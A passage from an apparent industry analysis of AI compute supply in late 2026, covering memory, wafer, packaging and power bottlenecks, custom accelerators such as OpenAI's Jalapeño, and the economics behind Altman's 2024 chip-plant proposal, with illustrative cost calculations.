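Rivals can enter packaging more easily than processor manufacturing, because it needs much coarser patterns and no EUV machines. Intel sells a competing packaging process, EMIB. Among packaging companies, Nvidia has agreed deals worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, and billions more will be invested in capacity at SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the small circuit boards under the packages, will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to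 more than 3.5 times its present level.

Rack assembly is probably the easiest step to expand, because Foxconn and its competitors work from finished parts. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia as saying that its hyperscale partners got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. But a rack can't ship with a part missing, so a shortage elsewhere may delay the assembler.

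### Buildings and power

Chips come from a few global suppliers, but power depends on each site's utility, grid operator and local authority. Many companies can put up a building, but a site with a large grid connection is much harder to find. The Ohio campus for OpenAI already has land and a tenant, yet it needs about two years to open its first building. Its first 4.25 gigawatts are spread over nine buildings, so the capacity will arrive about half a gigawatt at a time.

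Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene site, had a pause on grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause holds up projects still waiting for permission to connect and makes developers' existing connections more valuable. A developer can get around the grid with its own gas turbines or batteries, but these also have waiting lists and need permits.

Nvidia is now also paying attention to this step. Colette Kress, who became its interim chief executive in November, said that land, power and building shells would be a priority when it considers future financing deals, although each needs careful scrutiny, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). This suggests that Nvidia thinks a lack of buildings could limit its sales, since a chip company otherwise has little reason to finance them.

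### From wafers to one gigawatt

A rough calculation shows how much of each part a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators needs. It rests on the following assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one processor die | 858 mm² | The largest area a standard EUV machine can print at once (26 × 33 mm); Nvidia's dies are about this size |
| Share of dies that work | 70% | Illustrative guess |
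| Processor dies per accelerator | 2 | Nvidia's published design |
| HBM stacks per accelerator | 8, each with 12 dies | Nvidia's published design, with the usual HBM4 stack |
| IT power per accelerator | 2.8 kW | Twice the figure for Colossus 1 |

The power figure includes each accelerator's share of the other equipment in the data centre. Anthropic's numbers for Colossus 1 (more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 older GPUs) imply just under 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Rubin has two large dies where the older Hopper chip has one, so double the power per accelerator is a reasonable guess.

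The number of whole dies of area A that fit on a wafer of diameter d is commonly approximated as πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A). The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 858 mm² die, this gives 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60 dies. At a yield of 70%, 42 of them work, enough for 21 accelerators with two dies each.

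At 2.8 kilowatts per accelerator, one gigawatt can power about 357,000 accelerators, or nearly 5,000 racks of 72. Making them takes about 17,000 wafers of processor dies and 2.9 million HBM stacks, which contain 34 million memory dies. If the yield were 50% instead of 70%, the processor dies would take about 24,000 wafers. The whole data centre needs more wafers than either estimate, because the ordinary processors and network chips in each rack also come from advanced wafers.

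Packaging may need more wafers than the processors do. If each package is five times the size of a single exposure, about 12 fit on a packaging wafer, so a gigawatt of capacity needs roughly 30,000 packaging wafers. At nine times the size, only about five would fit. Packages this large waste space at the edges of a round wafer, which is one reason TSMC is developing CoPoS, a process that uses rectangular panels instead.

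The calculation also shows why Nvidia is willing to pay so much for memory. Huang's figure of more than $40 billion in Nvidia revenue per gigawatt works out to about $112,000 per accelerator. Nvidia can't ship an accelerator that is missing one of its eight HBM stacks, so the shadow price of that stack can be far above its usual market price.

### How the scarcest part limits the total

AI accelerators need their inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits how much capacity can run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's supply includes enough wafers for 30 gigawatts, packaging for 25, powered buildings for 22 and memory for 20. Only 20 gigawatts can run. Adding wafers for another 5 gigawatts would not change that, but adding memory for another 2 would raise the total to 22. Any further increase would require more powered buildings as well as more memory.

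Designers can change the proportions a little. Some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from HBM stacks of 12 dies to stacks of eight. The 34 million memory dies for one gigawatt would then make 4.3 million stacks instead of 2.9 million, enough for one and a half gigawatts. SK Hynix also describes the change as a way to get more stacks from a limited supply. Each accelerator ends up with less memory, though 董 reports that higher-capacity dies in HBM4E could make up for much of the loss.

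The total can also fall short because different companies have different shortages. If one developer has chips for 3 gigawatts but power for only 1, and another has power for 3 but chips for only 1, together they can run only 2 gigawatts, even though they have enough chips and power for 4. Each would correctly name a different bottleneck. If the first put its spare chips in the second's buildings, they could run all 4. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 was a similar trade.

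### Who gets the scarce output

Price partly determines who gets memory chips. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties in the third quarter, while its shipments rose by about 10%. Samsung says memory for phones has been getting scarcer since late 2025 because AI servers take so much of the supply, and it expects the smartphone market to shrink in 2027. Its division for phones, televisions and appliances has lost money for two quarters in a row, mostly because of the high cost of memory and other parts, while its chip division has earned record profits. AI companies can therefore increase their share of memory faster than the world's output grows, as long as they can outbid the makers of cheaper products.

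Long-term contracts also help determine who gets chips. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 major customers, typically for five years. The price follows the market within an agreed range, which protects the supplier if prices collapse and the customer if they soar. Customers also put down deposits to show they intend to buy, which should discourage the duplicate requests that inflate apparent demand in a shortage. Samsung has such contracts with 10 large customers, is negotiating with another 10 and wants them to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030.

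Nvidia has reserved more supply than anyone else whose numbers are public. Its supply and capacity commitments have grown from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $390 billion, of which $203 billion falls in the financial year that begins in early 2027. Kress also said that Nvidia might prepay suppliers or help them financially in other ways so that they can expand faster. A prepayment gets the buyer a place in the queue and gives the supplier money to build with, but the buyer loses money if it turns out not to need the parts.

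Suppliers also look at whether a customer can pay. SK Hynix says it examines customers' financial health, access to funding and the state of their other supply chains before it counts their forecasts in its own investment plans. A young developer with large losses would do badly in such a review, however good its models are. It can avoid the review by renting from a hyperscaler or buying from Nvidia, both of which have the money and reserved supply. A developer that designs its own accelerator still has to compete for the same kinds of wafers, memory and packaging.

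Scarcity raises developers' costs only after a delay. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour orders it had already accepted, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January. It plans new prices for the following financial year. ASML has also negotiated higher prices with its main customers, and these prices will take full effect from 2028.

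### Why suppliers don't expand faster

A lack of money can't explain the memory shortage. SK Hynix is returning about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than Samsung is investing in its chip division this year. SK Hynix's 80% operating margin would also seem to give it a strong incentive to build as quickly as possible.

Memory makers have been through many gluts. They sell similar products and have very high fixed costs, so when demand drops they keep their plants running and prices collapse. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division both made heavy losses in the last slump, in 2023. A plant that a company starts building in a boom may well open in the next slump. Foundries have a similar problem. Samsung put off equipping its plant in Taylor, Texas, when it lacked customers for it, and is only now making the site the centre of its foundry investment.

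Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that the memory industry's boom-and-bust pattern is, for now, giving way to a business with contracts and limited supply. Contracts reduce the risk of building a plant, but a five-year contract covers only part of the plant's life, and deposits won't make up for years of lost orders if a large customer fails. Suppliers also earn more from each chip while chips are scarce. With only three large memory makers, each knows that a big new plant would push down the price of everything it already sells, so they might all expand slowly without agreeing to.

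권 and 박 report that SK Hynix has compromised by bringing forward construction of the bare buildings for new plants, while planning to open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Equipment is a large part of a plant's cost, so the company can save a good deal of construction time without committing most of the money. It will have some empty buildings if the AI boom ends, but if demand continues, its main delay will be the wait for machines, including ASML's.

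### Which shortage matters most now

Suppliers tend to name their own product as the bottleneck. In January 2026, TSMC's management said that its wafers, not power, were the main limit on AI because the big cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). SK Hynix says the same of memory. In June, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication that doesn't sell chips, pointed to power instead.

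Power doesn't appear to be the main limit worldwide. If it were, finished accelerators would pile up and buyers would put off their orders. This has happened in places. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. But a year later, Nvidia says that demand still exceeds what it can supply, and it has just committed to far more parts. Customers could be stockpiling chips for buildings that aren't ready, but Nvidia's Rubin chips are too expensive and go out of date too soon for that to explain demand on this scale.

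The evidence for a memory shortage is stronger because so much of it comes from what buyers do. They are paying much more each quarter, accepting shorter stacks and putting down deposits for supplies years away. Nvidia's latest increase in commitments was mainly for memory. SK Hynix's own forecasts for 2027 fit this too. It expects the large cloud companies to have more than twice as much power capacity secured as a year earlier, while the DRAM demand that the market can meet grows by only about 25%. (AI companies will get more than that by outbidding phone makers, and secured power isn't the same as a working connection, so the real gap is smaller.)

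TSMC's decision to add another 3-nanometre plant, and the overflow of demand at Samsung, suggest that wafers are nearly as scarce as memory. Their scarcity is harder to judge, though, because TSMC doesn't raise its prices as much as a shortage would allow. Its gross margin fell slightly in the third quarter, to 66.4%, whereas memory prices have risen sharply, but that margin is a poor measure of how many orders TSMC has turned down.

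In early December 2026, memory is probably what limits the world's supply of new AI compute, while the opening date of a particular site more often depends on power. A developer may have a grid connection but no chips, or chips but no building, so its own limit can differ from the global one. The global limit may also change around 2028, when memory makers and foundries both want to open new plants. ASML already expects to have too few EUV machines for them that year.

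## Custom chips and second suppliers

Most developers depend on Nvidia for accelerators, but the largest also use chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and smaller companies, and some are designing their own. OpenAI has announced almost 17 gigawatts from suppliers other than Nvidia. Only a small part of that can be running in early December 2026, and most of it depends on the same Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips.

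### Why developers look beyond Nvidia

The simplest reason for a developer to design its own chip is price. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so about a quarter of what a customer pays covers the cost of making the product. A developer with its own chip pays a design partner's margin instead. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes the margin of OpenAI's partner, Broadcom, as lower than Nvidia's but still high.

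Developers also want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, and another supplier may have its own wafers and memory in reserve. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists extra capacity among OpenAI's motives, alongside lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia.

A developer can also design a chip for its own workloads. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, so its designers could concentrate on moving weights quickly from memory to the arithmetic units. But OpenAI still needs chips from Nvidia and others for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

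Finally, a developer whose models already run on other chips can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. This threat is weak at the moment because Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else, but it would be much stronger in a glut.

### Designing a custom chip

OpenAI shares the work on Jalapeño with several companies. Its engineers decide how the chip's parts should work, including the arithmetic units, the memory and the connections between them. Broadcom turns this design into a physical layout that a foundry can manufacture, and supplies the networking. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, helps build the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

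The design stage ends with the tape-out, when the designers send the finished files to the foundry. OpenAI (2026) claims that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. The figures probably differ because they start at different points. Nine months before November 2025 was February 2025, and OpenAI says its models began helping with the design early that year.

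There is a long delay between tape-out and a working data centre. By August 2026, OpenAI had spent only about three months testing finished chips, and the foundry was already producing a revised version with roughly 25% better performance per watt. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027, more than three years after the project began.

Designing a chip on the most advanced processes costs several hundred million dollars by industry estimates, and the developer also has to pay for software. If the whole programme costs $1 billion and the chip saves a tenth of the roughly $40 billion that Nvidia expects to earn per gigawatt, the developer recovers its money after deploying a quarter of a gigawatt. That is a small amount for OpenAI but far more than most companies will ever need.

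The greater risk is that the chip arrives late or performs badly. Microsoft began its Maia programme around 2019, and Shan and colleagues say that neither Microsoft nor Meta has succeeded with its custom chips. A developer also has to go on paying for new generations to keep up with Nvidia. OpenAI is already well into developing its second chip and has started planning a third.

### Moving models to another chip

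In principle any accelerator can run any model, but writing the software is difficult. For each operation in a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, the accelerator needs a small program called a kernel, which engineers tune to that chip's memory and arithmetic units. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, gives customers years of accumulated kernels and tools. For another chip, engineers have to redo much of this work.

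Engineers first rewrite the kernels, then check that the model's answers are still as good. Small differences matter here because Nvidia and OpenAI use different 4-bit formats for storing numbers. They also have to divide the model among many chips, adapt the software that schedules users' requests, and find the faults that appear only under heavy use. Engineers repeat some of this work for every new model on every family of chips.

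Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* argued in early 2026 that this software takes years to mature. OpenAI has since made considerable progress in months. Some of Jalapeño's kernels run to about 3,000 lines, but OpenAI's programming tool Codex writes many of them. In less than two weeks, the team more than doubled the chip's output at some settings. Codex also wrote kernels for a technique in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that OpenAI had never implemented.

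This weakens CUDA as a barrier, at least for inference at a company with excellent engineers and its own coding models. Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. AMD hopes to lower that barrier for its other customers too. Under a deal for 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, Claude will help develop ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, according to Constantin's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (2026).

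Switching costs also affect what a used chip is worth. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies are set up to use them. Higher lease costs may therefore offset some of what a developer saves on the chip.

### What OpenAI has ordered and what has arrived

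OpenAI has four main supply agreements for chips other than Nvidia's. The newest is with TensorWave, a neocloud that runs only AMD hardware (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*).

| Supplier | Announced capacity | Agreement | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet, October 2025 | First chips shipped; most output due in late 2027 |
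| AMD | 6 GW | Definitive agreement, October 2025 | Racks in production; large-scale use due in 2027 |
| Cerebras | 750 MW through 2028 | Contract, January 2026 | Some systems in use |
| TensorWave | 457 MW for six years | Contract, November 2026 | First capacity due in the first half of 2027 |

The 10 gigawatts from Broadcom are the least certain because they were agreed in a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the parties sign a full contract. Broadcom has started to ship Jalapeño, but OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems to be in place this year. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays a report from 1 December that OpenAI is in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips at a site it will lease from SB Energy. Reuters could not verify the report, and 300 megawatts would be only 3% of the announced total. Broadcom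 thinks it could reach more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2028. OpenAI won't necessarily own all the Jalapeño chips, since Microsoft may buy 40% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD is firmer and includes warrants that let OpenAI buy AMD shares as it installs the chips. Deployment was meant to begin in the second half of 2026. In July, AMD said its Helios racks were in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). By 1 November, AMD had installed its first Helios racks at Meta, which was still testing them, according to *AMD установила первые системы Helios в дата-центрах крупнейшего партнёра по ИИ* (2026). OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have more than a small part of its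 6 gigawatts. It also has to share AMD's output with Anthropic and with Meta, which plans to take up to 6 gigawatts.

The TensorWave deal is part of the AMD partnership, so adding its 457 megawatts to AMD's 6 gigawatts would probably count the same chips twice. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) puts TensorWave's installed capacity at 35 megawatts. TensorWave has to expand about 13-fold by early 2028, and neither it nor OpenAI has named the sites.

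Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies, which saves the time that separate chips spend exchanging data. Its systems suit customers who will pay for very fast answers, and OpenAI was using some by early 2026.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google began work on its TPUs in 2013 and for years kept them for its own services and cloud customers. In 2026 it started selling them directly to some customers, according to *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Google's parent company expects to record most of the revenue from these sales in 2027. OpenAI has rented TPUs since 2025 and reportedly wants to buy some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* notes that the terms aren't final. Oracle will also offer TPUs in its cloud, which should increase the number of companies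 that know how to use them.

Anthropic is the largest outside user of Google's TPUs. Broadcom shipped large numbers of Ironwood, the seventh generation, to Google and Anthropic between May and July, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* reports that Anthropic plans to install 5 gigawatts of the next generation in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. This capacity is still only planned, but Anthropic already uses TPUs in quantity, which puts it ahead of OpenAI.

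Amazon's Trainium chips are also already in use, by Anthropic at New Carlisle. Amazon has designed AI chips since at least 2018, when it launched one called Inferentia. Google and Amazon both used the early generations of their chips in their own large businesses, so they could improve the designs before they had to win over outside developers.

### Price and performance

The best public test of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied the numbers and SemiAnalysis staff confirmed only some of the runs, in OpenAI's laboratory. In that test, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in almost every setting. Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* cites OpenAI's own figures of up to 1.9 times the work per watt and 3.6 times lower latency (the delay before a user gets an answer).

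Jalapeño should be compared with Blackwell's successor, Rubin, though, because Nvidia was already shipping it. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño also produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and roughly as many per dollar. The Rubin results came from Nvidia and its customer CoreWeave, so this compares one vendor's figures with another's. The tests also used older open models and single requests of moderate length, not the long, many-step tasks that agents carry out, which put more strain on the software.

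The test understates Jalapeño in one respect, because only Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so OpenAI could have a large price advantage if it works as well on Jalapeño.

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, goes further and says Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He also says the newest TPU matches or surpasses Rubin. Both claims come from a seller, and the first is hard to reconcile with the near-tie that Shan and colleagues found, unless Tan meant an older GPU. Amazon, also a vendor, claims that Trainium saves 30% to 40% on certain workloads.

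Broadcom's sales forecast gives another way to compare prices. Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, for about 30 gigawatts of capacity. That is less than $12 billion per gigawatt, against more than $40 billion for Nvidia's Rubin platform. But Nvidia's figure covers much more of the equipment in a rack. Broadcom also closed a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt, which suggests that the full cost is much closer to Nvidia's. (The financing may cover things that Nvidia doesn't sell, so the real saving could be larger.)

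### More sellers, same factories

A second supplier protects a developer if the first one raises its prices, ships late or sells a faulty product. It offers much less protection against problems at TSMC, because Jalapeño and Rubin use the same family of 3-nanometre processes, the same kind of packaging and HBM4 memory. An earthquake or a blockade that closed TSMC's plants in Taiwan would stop production of both.

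There are fewer independent suppliers than there appear to be, because Broadcom works on both Jalapeño and Google's TPUs. If OpenAI buys TPUs as well, it will depend on Broadcom for both. Anthropic accounts for about half of the roughly 32 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore be competing for Broadcom's output.

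OpenAI may also be trying to use more manufacturers. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that in September the company disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably already supplies Jalapeño's HBM. The partnership would give OpenAI a second source of processors only if Samsung's foundry makes them.

### When a second supplier adds capacity

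Suppose memory makers can supply enough HBM for 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and Nvidia has reserved most of it. A developer that can't get more chips from Nvidia orders 2 gigawatts from Broadcom, which has reserved its own memory. The developer gets its chips sooner, but another customer has to wait, and total supply is still 20 gigawatts a year. Total output rises only if the new chip gets more work out of the scarce part, does without it, or brings in orders that lead suppliers to expand.

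Jalapeño probably needs more memory per gigawatt than Rubin. Shan and colleagues give its memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes a second, at 10 gigabits per pin. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins and delivers about 2.56 terabytes a second at that speed, so the chip has six stacks. A set of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts each. One gigawatt would therefore power 800,000 chips with 4.8 million stacks, compared with the earlier estimate of 2.9 million for Rubin.

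Jalapeño would have to produce about 1.7 times as many tokens per megawatt as Rubin to match Rubin's output from the same amount of memory. Its present lead may be smaller, although speculative decoding could make up the difference. At a site short of power, any lead in tokens per megawatt adds output. Shan and colleagues say power is OpenAI's own limit, so Jalapeño may suit OpenAI well even if it does little for the global memory shortage.

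Cerebras avoids the memory shortage because it stores weights on the wafer itself and needs no HBM. Its 750 megawatts are therefore more likely to be a real addition, though it still uses TSMC's wafers. TSMC makes the main processor dies of AMD's MI450 series on its 2-nanometre process, so they don't compete directly with Rubin for 3-nanometre wafers, but AMD still has to find HBM4 and packaging.

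Broadcom says it has secured the wafers, memory and substrates (the small circuit boards under the packages) for its 2027 and 2028 forecasts. Reserving existing parts only changes who gets them, but Broadcom's new substrate plant in Singapore, due to start work in the 2027 financial year, should add to the supply. Tan said in September that Broadcom could ship significantly more than it had forecast, but that he kept the forecast down partly because customers might not be able to install the chips on time.

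## The case for building chip plants, and Altman's 2024 proposal

Custom chips and second suppliers mostly change who gets the output of existing plants, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to build more plants. In late 2023 he was raising money for a chip company, and within months the idea had grown into a worldwide network of chip plants with a reported price of up to $7 trillion. OpenAI dropped it within a year. Altman was right that TSMC was building too little capacity, but the economics of chip plants help explain why TSMC did not want to take part in his plan.

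### The economics of a leading-edge plant

A plant that makes the most advanced chips cost $20 billion to $30 billion in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*. The New York Times' *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024) puts the cost at up to $43 billion. Building one takes two to three years, according to notes on Thompson's *TSMC Earnings, The TSMC Brake Revisited, Why AI Needs Foundry Competition* (2026). The owner therefore has to guess demand years ahead, and that demand has to last long enough to earn back the investment.

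Most of a chip plant's costs are fixed, so it has to run nearly full to be profitable. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* estimates that a plant loses money when it runs below 75% to 80% of capacity.

The owner also needs a high yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a slightly misaligned layer can ruin a chip, and a new process usually starts with many such faults. Engineers reduce these faults by running many wafers, testing the chips and adjusting the steps that went wrong, so yields improve faster at a plant with more orders. TSMC made about 92% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), so its engineers had far more wafers to learn from than their rivals did. Chiam, Xie and Wang note in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that even TSMC had yield problems with the first version of its 3-nanometre process.

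Experienced people are also scarce. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover, in *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star*, that a limited number of people know how to run an advanced plant. A new company would have to hire them from TSMC, Samsung or Intel, which would slow those companies' expansion.

The supply of EUV machines is another limit. If a large plant needs 15 of them (a rough guess), three dozen plants would need 540. ASML would take more than 12 years to make that many at its 2025 rate, or about five years at the rate it might reach in 2028, even if it supplied no one else.

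### What an empty or faulty plant does to the cost of a chip

The cost of each working chip is (F/(uC) + v)/(Ny). F is the plant's fixed cost per year, C is the number of wafers it could process in a year, and u is its utilisation, the share of that capacity it uses. Materials and energy cost v per wafer, each wafer holds N chips, and y is the yield.

Suppose a plant costs $25 billion, its owner writes that off over five years, and staff and upkeep cost another $1 billion a year. F is then $6 billion a year. Suppose also that the plant can process 400,000 wafers a year, materials and energy cost $3,000 per wafer, and each wafer holds 60 large processor dies, as in the earlier calculation for Rubin. These inputs are invented, except for the price of the plant and the number of dies.

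| Utilisation | Cost per wafer | Per good chip, 30% yield | Per good chip, 50% yield | Per good chip, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $33,000 | $1,833 | $1,100 | $786 |
| 75% | $23,000 | $1,278 | $767 | $548 |
| 100% | $18,000 | $1,000 | $600 | $429 |

A newcomer with a half-empty plant and a 30% yield pays more than four times as much per good chip as an established foundry with a full plant and a 70% yield. The newcomer may also struggle to close this gap, because customers avoid plants with poor yields, and without their orders its engineers have fewer wafers to learn from.

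But these costs are small for a customer that badly needs accelerators. At a 70% yield, running the plant half empty adds $357 to each die, or about $700 to a Rubin accelerator, which has two dies. Nvidia expects revenue of roughly $112,000 per accelerator. Even counting the other advanced chips in the rack, the empty half of the plant would add only a few per cent to the price. The best argument for Altman's plan starts from the fact that a customer could easily afford spare capacity that would ruin a foundry.

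### The argument for a developer-led plant

The argument is that AI companies will want more chips than foundries plan to make, that foundries won't close the gap on their own but would if offered money and guaranteed orders, and that an AI developer is the right party to arrange both.

In January 2024, Altman believed the industry had to act immediately to have enough chips near the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024). A shortage had arrived by March 2026, when Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for two years. They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Creative Strategies estimated that TSMC was making 20% to 25% fewer wafers than customers would have bought, and that it could have used three or four more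 plants.

A chip shortage today doesn't guarantee that a new plant will be full in 2031. In arguing for more infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) noted that the number of ChatGPT messages was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in four years. A small error in the growth rate would greatly change such a forecast, and more efficient models can answer many more messages with the same chips.

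The case that foundries will build too few plants is stronger. TSMC has to pay for empty plants if it builds too many, but if it builds too few, its existing plants stay full and its customers lose the sales they could have made with more chips. Thompson calls the effect of these incentives the "TSMC brake".

At a price of $22,000 per wafer, the example plant earns $1.6 billion a year when full and loses $6 billion a year when empty. If those are the only two possibilities, the foundry should build it only if the chance of filling it is above 79%. If customers would make another $10 billion a year from the chips of a full plant, the combined gains justify building it when that chance is above 34%. Between 34% and 79%, a sensible foundry will therefore turn down a plant that is worth building for the industry as a whole.

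TSMC's behaviour fits this fairly well. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues found that TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, admitted that the company had invested too little, according to the notes on Thompson. *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026) cites a report by The Information that TSMC had also told Nvidia and Broadcom it couldn't give them all the capacity they wanted.

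However, TSMC did react to the shortage. It spent $41 billion in 2025, announced in January that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and later raised that plan to $60 billion to $64 billion. Its caution also protects its customers, who need it to stay solvent. Creative Strategies considers its approach reasonable.

Guaranteed orders could in principle close the gap. If a customer promises to pay for the wafers whether or not it needs them, the foundry no longer has to be 79% sure of demand. But the foundry is protected only if the customer can afford to keep that promise. In 2024 OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). A single empty plant like the one in the example would have cost more per year than OpenAI's entire revenue. OpenAI's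 guarantee would have needed a much richer backer, such as a sovereign wealth fund (a state's investment fund).

Spending more also increases the supply of machines and skilled workers only slowly. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects ASML, which makes EUV machines, to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030 (*Dylan Patel*, 2026 interview). A large enough prepayment might get ASML to expand faster, but until then a new plant would mostly take EUV machines that would otherwise have gone to other plants.

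The hardest claim to support is that an AI developer should organise all this. A developer does see its own demand before anyone else does, and it gains a great deal from cheaper compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* (October 2025), Altman said that power, data centres, chip capacity and paying customers all have to arrive at the same time. A foundry can't arrange that by itself, but a developer can bring together companies that would otherwise wait for each other.

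But the plant needs many customers to keep running at capacity, and a developer competes with some of them. TSMC only manufactures, so chip designers can give it their plans without helping a rival. Google might hesitate to send its TPU designs to a plant tied to OpenAI. More wafers would also lower prices for developers that had paid nothing towards the plant. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have more money and larger orders, so they could offer a foundry better guarantees.

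Thompson's solution to the "TSMC brake" is different. He argues in his newsletter, Stratechery (2026), that hyperscalers and chip companies should build up a competitor to TSMC. Intel and Samsung already have plants and engineers, so this is more practical than starting a new company, but Wccftech reports that chip designers still see moving away from TSMC as the greater risk.

### From a chip company to a network of plants

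Altman's venture began as a plan to design chips. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed him, Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East for a new chip* (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on the project, code-named Tigris. The company, which didn't exist yet, would make chips similar to Google's TPUs, compete with Nvidia and reduce OpenAI's running costs. Altman had discussed Tigris and a separate consumer-device venture with SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and wanted tens of billions of dollars for the two. Microsoft was interested in backing the chip venture.

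Altman returned to OpenAI within a week and resumed the fundraising. Ludlow and colleagues reported that by January 2024 he also planned to build a global network of chip plants with leading chipmakers, and had held talks with SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The talks with G42 alone had concerned $8 billion to $10 billion, less than half the cost of one plant at the top of Tom's Hardware's range.

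Altman also approached people with access to much more money. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* carried a Financial Times report that he was talking to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42 and the $800 billion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, among other funds. Altman was also discussing a manufacturing partnership with TSMC. OpenAI would be the venture's main customer, but it wasn't clear whether OpenAI would own it.

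The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account of the structure in February. HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others* quotes its description of a partnership in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies would pay for the plants and existing chipmakers would run them. OpenAI would promise to be a significant customer. Having TSMC's experienced engineers run the plants would avoid the worst problem of a new entrant, but the plan couldn't work without TSMC or one of its few rivals.

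### What the $7 trillion was for

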